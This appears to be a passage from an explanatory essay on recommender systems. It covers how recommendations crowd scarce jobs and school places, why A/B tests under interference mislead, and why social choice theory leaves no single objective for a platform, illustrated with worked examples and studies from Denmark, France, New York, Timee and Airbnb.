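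The gains are also surprisingly large given how little people's searches changed. In the first four weeks, people who saw alternative occupations sent them a share of their applications only 0.6 percentage points higher than the control group's 26.5%. The decline in the gains is more convincing than their size, because it appears for all three types of advice and the researchers assigned the shares at random. A test on people who had been unemployed a year earlier found no such differences between the areas.

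### Setting a limit for each vacancy

The Danish results suggest that crowding can be reduced by advising fewer people or by giving different people different advice. The second approach requires optimising recommendations jointly, even if the recommender already chooses well for each person.

In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) compared job recommenders in two randomised experiments with the French public employment service. They argue that, to choose well for one person, a system should rank vacancies by *expected gain*, which combines how much the person would value a job with the chance of getting it. The table shows a simplified version with invented numbers, ignoring the burden of applying.

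| Job | Value if hired | Chance of being hired | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 30% | 1.2 |
| C | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |

A system that predicts what people like would recommend job A, one that predicts hiring would recommend job C, and one that ranks by expected gain would recommend job B. In the second French experiment, a recommender that approximated the expected-gain ranking drew substantially more clicks and applications than the two older systems, one based on stated preferences and the other on predicted hiring.

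However, the ranking treats the chance of being hired as fixed. If the service recommends job B to ten equally qualified people for one vacancy, each has at most a 10% chance. The expected gain falls to 0.4, which makes B the worst of the three. The French experiments compared ways of ranking jobs and were not designed to measure what happens when everyone gets the recommendations.

A congestion-aware recommender treats recommendations as an assignment with a limit on each vacancy. Let s_ij be how well vacancy j suits person i, and let x_ij be 1 if the system recommends j to i and 0 if it doesn't. The system chooses every x_ij together to maximise

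Σ s_ij x_ij

on the condition that no vacancy j goes to more than c_j people. If each person is to get one recommendation, that is a second condition. The limit c_j can be higher than the number of openings if the platform expects some people to ignore the recommendation.

The system can also replace the strict limit with a penalty for crowding. Nahum, Noti and colleagues (2023), in *Decongestion by Representation*, use an objective that in simplified form is

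(1 − λ) × fit − λ × excess demand

Here *fit* is the total value everyone's choices would have if there were room for all, *excess demand* is the number of people beyond each item's capacity, and λ sets the weight on avoiding crowds. In the earlier example, Maya and Tom both prefer restaurant A, which has one free seat.

| Plan | Fit | Excess demand | Score with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to A | 1.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
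| Maya to B, Tom to A | 1.7 | 0 | 1.36 |
| Tom to B, Maya to A | 1.2 | 0 | 0.96 |

The penalty makes moving someone worthwhile, and the fit term favours moving Maya because she loses less. If λ were below about 0.09, the system would still send both to A. If λ were 1, the objective would no longer favour moving Maya over moving Tom.

Large platforms can solve this problem for many people at once with *optimal transport*, a branch of mathematics that looks for the most efficient way to move quantities from one set of places to another. Given the total number of recommendations for each person and each vacancy, it divides people's recommendations among the vacancies. The solution also gives each vacancy a penalty, which is subtracted from its scores and is higher when more people want that vacancy. With a penalty of 0.3 on restaurant A, Maya's score for A falls from 0.9 to 0.6, below her 0.8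 for B, while Tom's 0.6 for A is still above his 0.3 for B. Nobody pays the penalty, although markets can use real prices for the same purpose. Once the software has worked out the penalties, it can again rank items for each person separately.

Nahum and colleagues keep the items the same and change the information that users see first. If many people want a rental with a sea view and a sunny balcony, a platform may spread demand by mentioning that the rental is quiet instead of mentioning the balcony, because people differ more in how much they care about quiet. They tested this with simulated choices, some based on real ratings. The method works best when the hidden features matter little to users. A platform that hid features that matter more would reduce crowding by leading people to worse choices.

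### New York's high schools

New York City assigns students to more than 900 high school programmes. Each student submits a ranked list, and a central algorithm matches the student to one programme. Since the 2024–25 admissions cycle, the city has shown students their estimated chance of an offer from each programme, with "high" meaning a chance of at least 99%.

*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the city to recommend high-performing programmes to students from middle schools that rarely sent anyone to them. The system recommended a programme only if it was within 45 minutes of the student's home and the student had a high estimated chance of an offer. But that estimate is a performative prediction, because the recommendations can change who applies.

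In a simulation based on 2024–25 applications, the researchers first recommended every suitable programme to every eligible student. The acceptance rate for students with a "high" chance fell below 80% at 7 of the 56 programmes when 20% of students followed a recommendation, and at 15 when 50% did.

They then calculated a limit for each programme as follows:

1. Start by recommending every programme to everyone eligible for it.
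2. Simulate the response by having a fixed share of students put one recommended programme at the top of their lists.
3. Run the matching algorithm on the new lists and check whether each programme still accepts enough of the students with a high chance.
4. Lower the limit for any programme that fails, raise it where there is room to spare, and repeat until the limits stop changing.

Within these limits, the software chooses the recommendations that maximise

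Σ √k_i

where k_i is the number of recommendations student i receives. The square root makes a student's first recommendation worth more than the second. Suppose the software can recommend programmes P and Q once each, and Dana qualifies only for P while Eli qualifies for both. Giving both to Eli scores √2, or 1.41, whereas giving P to Dana and Q to Eli scores 2. The table compares this balanced method with two others when 20% of students follow a recommendation.

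| Method | Recommendations | Students who received any | Acceptance rate at recommended programmes | Students matched to a recommended programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Limits only | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Limits and balancing | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

The balanced method made 39% fewer recommendations than the method without limits and produced 9% more matches. It most helped students with few alternatives. The acceptance rate rose from 51.6% to 76.2% among students with only one suitable programme, and from 91.3% to 95.8% among those with five or more. Limits without balancing avoided rejections but produced fewer matches than having no limits, because many recommendations went to students who already had others.

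In autumn 2025, the city emailed recommendations to the families of 444 randomly chosen students and compared these students with a control group of 822 others. The emails covered 15 programmes, with limits meant to keep acceptance at 95% or more even if 40% of students followed the recommendations. Of the students whose families got emails, 16.4% applied to a recommended programme, while 10.5% of the control group applied to one the system would have recommended to them. The shares who matched to such a programme were 5.6% and 3.3%, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

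The trial shows that families respond to the recommendations, but it provides little evidence about whether the limits prevent crowding. That evidence comes from the simulations. Among students in the trial who were still in contention for a recommended programme after the algorithm had considered their higher choices, none of the 25 in the email group was rejected from one, compared with 1 of 28 in the control group. Rejections were therefore rare even without the emails, and a few hundred emails could hardly crowd a system with about 70,000 applicants.

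A larger recommendation scheme would also depend more on forecasts. When Chiang and colleagues recalculated the limits using the next year's applications, 4 of the 15 programmes had a limit of zero because demand had grown so much that they could no longer meet the target even without recommendations. Limits based on the previous year's data would have sent more students to programmes with no room for them.

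### A platform for short jobs

In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) tested adjustable limits on Timee, a Japanese platform for jobs that often last a few hours. Workers save job listings they like and get a notification when an employer posts a shift for one of them. The existing recommender showed each worker the listings they were most likely to save, but many popular listings rarely had any shifts.

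The new system gives each listing a score that determines how many workers can see it. In each round, the score rises by 50 for every place an employer posts and by another 125 for every place left unfilled. It then falls in proportion to the listing's share of all recommendations. Suppose one listing has four places, two of them unfilled, and another has one place, which is filled. The first gains 450 points and the second gains 50. If each received half of the recommendations, each loses 250 points, so the first ends the round 200 points higher and the second 200 points lower.

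In simulations based on data from Hokkaido, 57.6% of workers looking for a shift found one under the existing recommender. The share rose to 64.2% with a fixed limit of 25 recommendations per listing, and to 70.0% with the adjustable system. The adjustable system concentrated recommendations more than the existing one did, but on listings that had work to offer. Equal exposure is therefore a poor goal when listings differ in capacity.

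Timee then used the new system in Aomori prefecture for a month in early 2026 and kept the old one in neighbouring Iwate. A random draw decided which prefecture got the new system. Compared with Iwate, Aomori gained about nine matches a day, and workers there were more likely to save a listing when they saw it. Sekiya and colleagues attribute the increase in saving mainly to less repetition, since the old system kept showing people the same listings.

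The share of posted places that workers filled did not change. It was already about 85%, and saved listings take time to build up, so a month may have been too short to see an effect. But if employers happened to post more shifts in Aomori that month, matches could have risen without the system filling any place that would otherwise have stayed empty. With one prefecture in each group, the experiment cannot rule this out.

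Dating apps face a similar problem because a popular person can answer only so many messages. Chiang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rios and others that improved match rates in two dating markets by changing whom users saw over time.

### Who gets the second choice

A congestion-aware system improves the total partly by steering some people away from their best match. Maya loses 0.1 only if A would have seated her, and if the system had sent both her and Tom there, she would have had an even chance of the seat. Comparing a recommendation with a person's favourite therefore overstates the loss when the favourite would have been crowded.

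Recommendations can also disadvantage people who received none. More than half of the programmes in New York's emails had more applicants than places the year before, so a student who gains a place there may take it from someone else. Chiang and colleagues chose to protect applicants with a high chance of an offer and let the system displace those with a lower chance. They estimate that if all eligible students followed the recommendations, 873 could match to the 15 programmes under the 95% target, compared with 42 in 2024–25. Matching more students than that would also displace applicants with a high chance, unless the city added places.

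Limiting who gets advice raises a different question of fairness. Altmann and colleagues suggest giving each type of advice to the people it helps most. Where few people received advice, suggesting alternative occupations increased working hours about four times as much for people whose own occupations had few vacancies as for those with better prospects. Focusing the advice on people with few vacancies would reduce crowding, but other job seekers would lose advice that could have helped them.

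The adjustable system may disadvantage small employers on Timee. In the simulations, it filled a smaller share of the places in listings that had few, because it directed workers to listings with more. Timee did not tell workers in Aomori that it had changed how it chose their recommendations. New York's emails, by contrast, named programmes that families could look up and ignore if the suggestion was poor. The city therefore has to guess how many families will follow its advice before it can set the limits.

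## Why standard experiments miss effects on other people

Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change by running an A/B test. They randomly assign people to a *treatment* group, which gets the new version, or a *control* group, which keeps the old one, and then compare outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so the platform can attribute a difference in outcomes to the change. This reasoning also assumes that each person's outcome doesn't depend on which version other people get, which statisticians call the *stable unit treatment value assumption*. The assumption fails when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, which is called *interference*.

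Before a launch, the platform needs to know how much the average outcome would change if everyone moved from the old version to the new one. An A/B test measures the difference in average outcome between two groups while both versions run side by side. These two quantities are equal apart from chance unless there is interference, which can make them differ in size or even have opposite signs.

### A gain that disappears at launch

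Suppose 100 equally qualified people are looking for work and employers will fill exactly 50 jobs. A job site gives advice to 20 people chosen at random, and 16 of them find jobs. That leaves 34 jobs for the other 80 people.

| Group | People | Jobs | Share who find work | Jobs expected if nobody had advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised | 20 | 16 | 80% | 10 |
| Not advised | 80 | 34 | 42.5% | 40 |
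| Everyone | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 |

The test shows a gain of 80 − 42.5 = 37.5 percentage points. But if the site advised everyone, employers would still fill 50 jobs and the share in work would still be 50%. In the test, the advised group gained six jobs and the rest lost six, so the estimate combines a rise of 30 points for the advised people with a fall of 7.5 points for the others. Repeating the test with 100,000 job seekers and 50,000 vacancies would make the estimate more precise but no closer to zero, which is the effect of advising everyone.

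### Four sources of interference

Competition for scarce goods, as in this example, tends to make a test overstate the effect of a change, because the control group loses part of what the treatment group gains. Contact between users often makes a test understate it. If a new feature leads people to post more, their friends in the control group may post more in reply, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

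Creators respond to the whole audience, so an experiment on 5% of users evaluates a new ranking on a catalogue that creators made for the old one.

Shared training data also link the treatment and control groups, because both versions of the recommender usually learn from the same logged data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes two ways this could happen in a field experiment on a video platform. Treated users' behaviour can change the shared model, and videos they watch more can get higher scores for everyone. Both would make the measured effect too small. Only 10% of users were treated, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

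### How two recommenders learn from each other

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the error from shared training data *symbiosis bias*. They model the outcome for user i as

Y_i = β_{z_i} + δ_{z_i} M + Σ_j w_ij γ_{z_i z_j}

Here z_i is the version that user i gets, 1 for new and 0 for old, and β is how well that version does before it learns from other users. M is the number of items available, and δ is the benefit of each additional item. The weight w_ij is how much user j's data inform user i's recommendations, and it is larger when their tastes are similar. γ is how useful the data produced by j's version are to i's version.

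Suppose the new version explores more than the old one. Exploring lowers each user's outcome by 1 unit, but the resulting data add 5 units per user, compared with 2 for data from the old version. Both versions learn equally well from either kind of data and benefit equally from a larger catalogue. If everyone switched, the average outcome would change by −1 + 5 − 2 = +2. But in an ordinary test, both versions learn from the same mixture of data, so both groups get the same benefit from it and the only difference between them is the loss from exploring. The test shows a loss of 1, so the platform rejects the better version.

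Brennan and colleagues compare three alternatives to the ordinary test. In a *data-diverted* test, each version trains only on its own group's data. A *co-diverted* test also divides the items, so each group sees only its own half of the catalogue. In a *cluster-randomised* test, the platform sorts similar users into clusters and gives everyone in a cluster the same version. The table applies the model to the example, with half the users on each version.

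| Situation | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone switches | −1 + 5 − 2 | +2 |
| Ordinary test | −1 + 3.5 − 3.5 | −1 |
| Data-diverted test | −1 + 2.5 − 1 | +0.5 |
| Cluster-randomised test, with 80% of learning inside clusters | −1 + 0.8 × (5 − 2) | +1.4 |

Data diversion gets the sign right but understates the gain because each version has only half the data. Clustering does better here, although it would do worse than diversion if less than half of the learning happened inside clusters. A co-diverted test would also show +0.5, but it would be further biased if one version depended more on a large catalogue.

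To check these ideas in a changing system, Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items that appeared gradually over 100 periods. They compared recommenders in pairs, including one that chose at random and two that learned from past choices. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overstated how often users followed a recommender's suggestions by nearly a factor of ten. All three alternatives reduced the error in the main comparison, co-diversion the most and clustering the least. Unlike clustering, the other two sometimes created an error in the opposite direction by depriving a recommender of data or items.

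They also examined a live test on a large global recommender that promoted recently published content in some countries, with 25% of the experiment's assignment going to treatment. In the control countries, engagement with recent content rose more where users tended to engage with the same content as users in treated countries. Shared training data would produce this pattern, because treated users help the system discover which new items appeal to people with similar tastes. The treated countries showed almost no such relationship, which suggests that the control version learned more from the treatment version than the reverse.

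The evidence is a correlation across countries, because the researchers did not randomly vary how similar the countries were. Users in two similar countries may also send each other links, and creators may publish more new content for both. Countries in the control group were probably not isolated from the treatment, but the result doesn't establish that training data caused the whole effect.

### When the test picks the wrong recommender

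A biased estimate may still lead to the right decision if the better version still scores higher. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) studied when the bias would lead to the wrong decision. They compared recommenders by *regret*, the total reward lost by not always showing the best item.

A *greedy* recommender, like the system that abandoned item B, always shows the item with the highest estimate, while UCB keeps exploring. The table shows how regret grows for each when UCB explores at the standard rate.

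| | Greedy recommender | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Serving all users alone | In proportion to the number of users | With the logarithm of the number of users |
| Sharing data in a test | Stays below a fixed limit | With the logarithm of the number of users |

In the test, only UCB loses reward by exploring, but the greedy recommender also learns from the data this produces, so it looks better. After a full launch, the greedy recommender would no longer have that data, and its regret would grow much faster than UCB's. This reversal in ranking also appeared in simulations with just two items and 100 rounds.

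The test picks the better recommender when the other is worse because it explores too much. A recommender that explores too much shows users poor items more often than necessary, even when it shares data with the other. Li and colleagues proved this for pairs of recommenders that both explore enough to keep finding the best item. They assumed that each item has a fixed average reward that is the same for every user, so their proofs do not cover systems whose users have different or changing tastes.

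They also propose a warning check for platforms that increase a new version's share of users in stages. If the overall average outcome falls as the version that looks better gets more users, that version may have been relying on the other version's exploration. The check takes little extra work because many platforms launch in stages anyway. But the fall may come only when almost nobody is left on the exploring version, and seasonal or economic changes could also cause a fall.

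### What it costs to separate the data

Training each version on separate data can also prevent a mistake that persists when versions share a log. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes two versions with different information about users. Suppose the new version has weather data and advertises umbrellas only when it rains. Without that data, the old version learns from the shared log that umbrella adverts get many clicks, so it shows them on sunny days too. The mistake would soon disappear if the old version trained only on its own recent records, but in a test with a shared log, the new version keeps adding misleading ones.

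However, each version then has less data to learn from, which hurts the version with fewer users more. If 5% of users get the new version, it may lose simply because the old one learns from 19 times as much data. A platform can make the comparison fairer by training the control version on an equally small group and leaving everyone else out of the analysis, but both versions will still perform worse than they would after a full launch. The platform also has to train and store two sets of models for every test. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, warn in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) that this can be prohibitively expensive.

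*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate data on a system that bids for advertising space. The researchers gave a new model all the traffic for two days so that it trained only on its own records. For the next two days, this reference model and an older model each handled half the traffic. The researchers then trained four copies of the new model on different selections of the resulting records and compared them with the reference for three days. A good method would produce a copy that behaved like the reference, whether or not clicks became cheaper.

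| Training records | Average cost per click | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 |
| All records from both models | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 |
| New model's records only | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 |
| Excluding old records with higher bids than the new model would make | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 |
| Excluding old records with large differences in bid or choice of advert | 24.94 | 10.78 to 131.49 |

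In the trial, separating the records barely helped, and the two filters came closer to the reference. But the intervals are wide, and the trial covered one advertiser on one exchange. In the simulation, separating the records came about eight times closer to the reference than sharing them did, while filtering on bids alone was no better than sharing everything. A platform therefore cannot assume that a filter chosen from a simulation will work in practice.

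### Randomising clusters at Airbnb

Cluster randomisation can also reduce interference from scarce goods and from contact if the people or items that affect each other are in the same cluster. Airbnb, a short-term rental platform, has tested it for both kinds of interference.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, compared two ways of assigning fees in an experiment with 2.6 million listings in March 2019. The treatment raised the fees that guests paid, while the control lowered them. Software first grouped listings that people tended to view in the same search session into clusters of up to 1,000. In a random quarter of the clusters, each listing had its own random assignment to higher or lower fees. In the rest, every listing in a cluster got the same assignment.

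When listings were randomised individually, higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing, compared with 0.277 when whole clusters of listings were randomised. The difference is 19.76% of the individual estimate, give or take about 9 percentage points. It probably arose because guests who saw listings with both fee levels switched to the cheaper ones, which they could not do if fees rose everywhere. Hosts copying each other is a less likely explanation, because only 21.3% had looked at a competing listing in their area during the previous month. The 19.76% is a lower bound on the bias, since some guests also compared listings in different clusters.

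The bias appeared larger where guests were scarce relative to listings, at 28.65% of the individual estimate, than where listings were scarce, at 12.05%. That would make sense, because almost every listing gets booked when listings are scarce. But the difference could be due to chance.

Contact between hosts biased Airbnb's tests in the opposite direction. Several hosts can manage a listing together, so giving one of them a new tool may also help a co-host in the control group. In *Experimental Design for Product Launches with Collaborative User Networks*, Kala and Wong (2026) estimate that randomising hosts individually understated the effect of product launches by about 25%. They instead randomised whole networks of co-hosts, splitting a few very large ones.

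Clustering makes estimates less precise because outcomes within a cluster tend to move together. In the fee experiment, the part with cluster randomisation had three times as many listings as the other part, but its estimate was only slightly more precise. In the co-host experiments, clustering multiplied the variance by between 1 and 1.5, which raises the standard error by at most 22%. Removing the bias also made the measured effect larger. For example, an effect of 4 that had appeared as 3 would now appear as 4, a rise of 33%. The effect was therefore at least as easy to detect as before. In the fee experiment, removing the bias made the measured effect smaller, so it did not offset the loss of precision.

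Another design, *two-sided randomisation*, randomly assigns both buyers and sellers to groups and applies the change only when both are in the treatment group. Holtz and colleagues note that it can reduce bias with little loss of precision, but it doesn't suit every change. For example, a host who gets a new pricing tool cannot use it for only some guests.

### Changing how many people get the treatment

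A *two-stage* design can measure the effects on both treated and untreated people. Researchers first randomly choose what share of people in each area will get the treatment, then randomly choose the people. In the job example, suppose some towns advise nobody and otherwise identical towns advise 20% of job seekers. Comparing the towns would show that advice raised the chance of work by 30 percentage points for those who got it and lowered it by 7.5 points for those who did not. The average effect across all job seekers in the advised towns would be 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 7.5 = 0.

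Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012) to study a programme that helped young, educated job seekers in France. In each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly set the share of eligible people assigned to the programme at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that after eight months people in the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term jobs than others in the same areas, but this advantage had disappeared after twelve months.

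Crépon and colleagues found that the gains came partly from losses among eligible people who did not get help, especially in weak labour markets, and concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. In an ordinary test that ended at eight months, the jobs those people lost would have counted as part of the programme's success.

The Danish experiment on job advice also varied the share of people treated. Such designs need many areas with little movement between them. A million users in ten cities provide only ten independent markets. The estimates apply only to the shares tested, so a careful comparison of 10% and 20% may poorly predict the effect of treating everyone if crowding begins at 60%.

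### Switching the whole market

In a *switchback* experiment, everyone gets the same version at any given time, and the platform switches versions between periods in a random order. A delivery service might use the new version on Monday and Wednesday and the old one on Tuesday. Treated and untreated users then never compete at the same time, and the platform doesn't have to divide its market into clusters.

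When a platform alternates between two versions over time, one period can interfere with the next. A guest may find a rental under the old version on Monday and book it under the new one on Tuesday, so it is unclear which version led to the booking. Holtz and colleagues note that this is a particular problem for Airbnb, where people often visit the site several times over days or weeks before booking. Training data also carry over unless the platform keeps each version's records separate. Longer periods reduce the carry-over but leave fewer periods to compare, and demand may change between them. Users may also dislike a service that keeps changing.

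### Effects that reach both groups

Suppose a new ranking gives treated users 2 more units of value but drives away creators everyone enjoyed, so every user also loses 3 units. The treatment group ends up 1 unit worse off and the control group 3 units worse off. The test shows a gain of 2, although a launch would leave everyone worse off than before. More users or a longer test would not correct this, because both groups have lost the same creators.

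A short test may also end before creators leave. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, per-user matching was ahead only in the first period, so a one-period test would favour the wrong policy. If the test covered only a tenth of users, Ben might keep enough viewers among the other nine-tenths to stay, so even a long test would miss the loss.

Creators' responses can also make a change better than it looked in testing. Zheng and Zhao describe a new format for thumbnails in Roblox's recommendations. Roblox introduced it in two phases, each to a different group of users. Both times, the test before launch found no clear effect, but the analysis afterwards found an improvement. Creators had updated their images to suit the format, and the recommender may have shown games that looked good in it more often. Zheng and Zhao do not give the size of the improvement, and a comparison over time may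 include the effects of other changes.

Effects on norms are even harder to test. If a ranking rewards scornful replies, people may gradually start to see scorn as normal, including people in the control group who read and answer the same posts. Randomising by community or country could measure some of this, but the experiment might have to last years, and the platform would probably change many other things in the meantime.

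In a simulation, unlike in a live experiment, researchers can run the same community once with everyone on the old version and once with everyone on the new one. Brennan and colleagues used this comparison to calculate the error of each test design. Holtz and colleagues suggest that platforms use simulations to choose a design before running a live experiment. But the choice depends on the simulation's assumptions. When Brennan and colleagues varied how clearly users' tastes divided into groups, the most biased design for one of their recommenders changed from ordinary or cluster randomisation to co-diversion.

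A simulation can also show how many creators would have to leave to cancel a gain measured in a test. To estimate how many would actually leave, a platform needs records of what creators did after earlier changes.

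## Why one objective cannot settle what a network of users should get

Better experiments would measure more accurately how a change affects users, creators and third parties, but the platform would still have to decide what to do. It normally decides with an objective, a formula that gives every possible set of recommendations one score. A platform can always write such a formula and look for the highest score, but users' preferences and behaviour alone don't determine which formula to use. Someone has to decide whose gains count and by how much.

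There are four main arguments that a single objective cannot settle what a network of users should get. Users' rankings may not combine into a consistent ranking for the group. The state that users reach by adjusting to one another may not maximise anything. Users may hide or distort what they want. Finally, the objective leaves out some harms, and the measures it includes can become less reliable once a platform optimises them. These arguments differ in strength, and some count as much against ranking for each user separately as against a central planner.

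### Three groups and three feeds

Suppose a platform has to choose one of three feed policies for everybody. "Newest" shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows, "Popular" shows the posts with the highest predicted engagement, and "Varied" mixes posts from many sources. Three groups of users, equal in size, rank the policies differently.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
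|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Newest | Popular | Varied |
| Group 2 | Popular | Varied | Newest |
| Group 3 | Varied | Newest | Popular |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer Newest to Popular, groups 1 and 2 prefer Popular to Varied, and groups 2 and 3 prefer Varied to Newest. Each group's ranking is consistent, but every policy loses to another by two groups to one. If the platform held a vote between two policies and then put the winner against the third, the policy left out of the first vote would always win, so whoever set the order of the votes would decide the result.

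In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not specific to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any number of individual rankings into one ranking for the group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, he asked such a rule to meet four conditions:

- It works for every consistent set of individual rankings.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
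- No single person's preferences always decide the group ranking.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Except in the simplest cases, such as a choice between only two options, no rule meets all four.

A points system shows how the last condition can fail. Suppose five users each give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Three of them rank the policies Newest, Popular, Varied, and the other two rank them Popular, Newest, Varied. Newest wins by 8 points to 7. If the two users who prefer Popular move Newest from second place to last, Newest drops to 6 points and Popular wins with 7. The group's order of Newest and Popular has reversed even though no user changed their own order of the two.

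Those two users therefore have a reason to lie about Varied, which they actually like least. This weakness is general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which states that any rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance must let one voter dictate the result, limit the result to two options, or sometimes reward a voter for a dishonest ballot.

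One way to avoid cycles is to restrict the preferences that people can have. For example, if policies differ only in the share of posts from strangers, and every user likes a policy less the further it is from their ideal share, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the preferences behind the classic voting cycle cannot have this form. If three policies are ordered by their share of posts from strangers, the middle one is never anyone's last choice, but each of the three policies above is last for one group. Real feeds differ in topic, tone, source and much else, so platforms can't count on users' preferences having this form.

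The theorems still leave a platform with usable rules. Boutilier and colleagues stress that aggregation can still be useful despite Arrow's result, which means that every rule without a dictator does something most people would find unreasonable for at least one set of preferences. They consider the theorem about dishonest ballots slightly less important in practice, because a user needs a lot of information about everyone else to manipulate the result, and successful manipulation often does little damage.

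### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Arrow's conditions let a rule use only the order in which people rank options. A planner who also knows how much each person would gain from each option, on a common scale, can rank the options by total gain, and that ranking will never contain a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner judging which outcome is best for society, unlike an official counting votes, may be justified in comparing people's welfare and may even need to. Arrow was sceptical of such comparisons.

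The next table gives each group a benefit from each policy. The numbers are invented but match the earlier rankings.

| | Newest | Popular | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Group 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 15 | **17** | 15 |
| **Benefit to the worst-off group** | 1 | 2 | **4** |
| **Total with group 1 counted twice** | **24** | 22 | 19 |

A planner who maximises total benefit chooses Popular. One who maximises the benefit to the worst-off group chooses Varied. One who counts group 1's benefit twice, perhaps because its members are children, chooses Newest. Each rule ranks the policies consistently from the same facts, so those facts cannot determine which rule to use.

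The choice of policy also depends on how each group's benefits are scaled. If group 2 tends to give more extreme answers in surveys, the planner might halve group 2's numbers. Group 2's ranking of the policies would stay the same, but the totals would become 14.5, 12 and 12.5, and Newest would win instead of Popular. Economists who design auctions avoid much of this problem by measuring benefits in money. Most recommenders charge users nothing for a recommendation, so they have no prices to use as a common scale.

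Boutilier and colleagues describe the weaknesses of the common rules. Maximising the total benefit can leave some people with very little, while maximising the benefit to the worst-off person can leave many others much worse off. A planner can combine the two by maximising the total while capping how much any user may lose compared with a baseline, such as ordinary per-user ranking, but must then choose the cap and the baseline. Boutilier and colleagues recommend declaring a social welfare function because it makes designers state their trade-offs, but they add that the function does not determine which trade-offs are right.

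### What users settle on may not maximise anything

A platform might try to avoid choosing weights by letting users adjust to one another and treating the result as the group's choice. This would be easier to defend if their adjustments worked like a search for the maximum of a shared objective, as they do in one class of games.

A *potential game* has a single function, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a participant's utility whenever any one participant changes their behaviour. If each person has a limited number of options and people keep making changes that benefit them, one at a time, the potential rises with every change, so they must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

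With two users there is a simple test. Suppose the first user controls a number x, the second controls a number y, and their utilities u_1 and u_2 vary smoothly with both. The game has a potential exactly when

∂²u_1/∂x∂y = ∂²u_2/∂x∂y

for every x and y. The left side is how much a rise in y changes the first user's incentive to raise x. The right side is how much a rise in x changes the second user's incentive to raise y.

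Now take a fan and a trendsetter. Each chooses how far to lean towards a style, with positive numbers for it and negative numbers against it. The fan wants to be on the same side as the trendsetter, who wants to be on the opposite side:

u_1 = xy

u_2 = −xy

The left side of the test is 1 and the right side is −1, so the game has no potential, and no single function describes both users' adjustments. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) uses the same pair of functions, written as losses instead of utilities, as a minimal example of players whose strategies cycle.

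Suppose both users repeatedly take a small step in the direction that increases their own utility. With a step size of 0.1, the new x is x + 0.1y and the new y is y − 0.1x. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, they move to (1, −0.1), then (0.99, −0.2), then (0.97, −0.3). After about 63 steps, they have gone once around the equilibrium at (0, 0) and are 37% further from it than when they started. Smaller steps reduce the outward drift, but even in the limit of infinitely small steps, the users follow a circle around the equilibrium and never reach it.

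The two utilities, xy and −xy, always sum to zero, so a planner who maximises the sum has no preference between any two outcomes. If the planner weights the users unequally, the choice of weights determines the plan. Giving the fan double weight makes the objective xy, and the best plan pushes both users as far as possible in the same direction, while giving the trendsetter double weight makes it −xy and pushes them in opposite directions. A planner who wants to help whichever user is worse off would instead keep at least one of x and y at zero.

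Most groups of users probably fall between full agreement and full conflict. Letcher and colleagues split the table of second derivatives for any smooth game into a symmetric part, which behaves like a potential game, and an antisymmetric part, which causes the circling. However, *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) notes that the game itself generally can't be split into two such games, so a platform can't simply isolate the part users agree on and optimise it.

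Letcher and colleagues also devised an adjustment to the steps that stops the circling and leads to stable points. It works for neural networks that a programmer can set up to use it, but a platform cannot make its users adjust their behaviour this way.

A game with a potential can still have a bad outcome for its players. Congestion games always have a potential. In these games, people choose among roads or other shared resources, and each additional user slows the rest. For roads, the potential adds up the delay that each driver would meet if drivers joined one at a time, and selfish choices reduce it. It leaves out the delay that each new driver causes to those already there. The potential for Pigou's two roads is therefore lowest when everyone takes the narrow road, although an even split would cut the average trip time by a quarter.

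Without a potential, a planner can still choose an objective and pursue it, but cannot find the objective by watching what users do. Even where a potential exists, its best value need not be the best outcome for the group.

### Users who steer what the system learns

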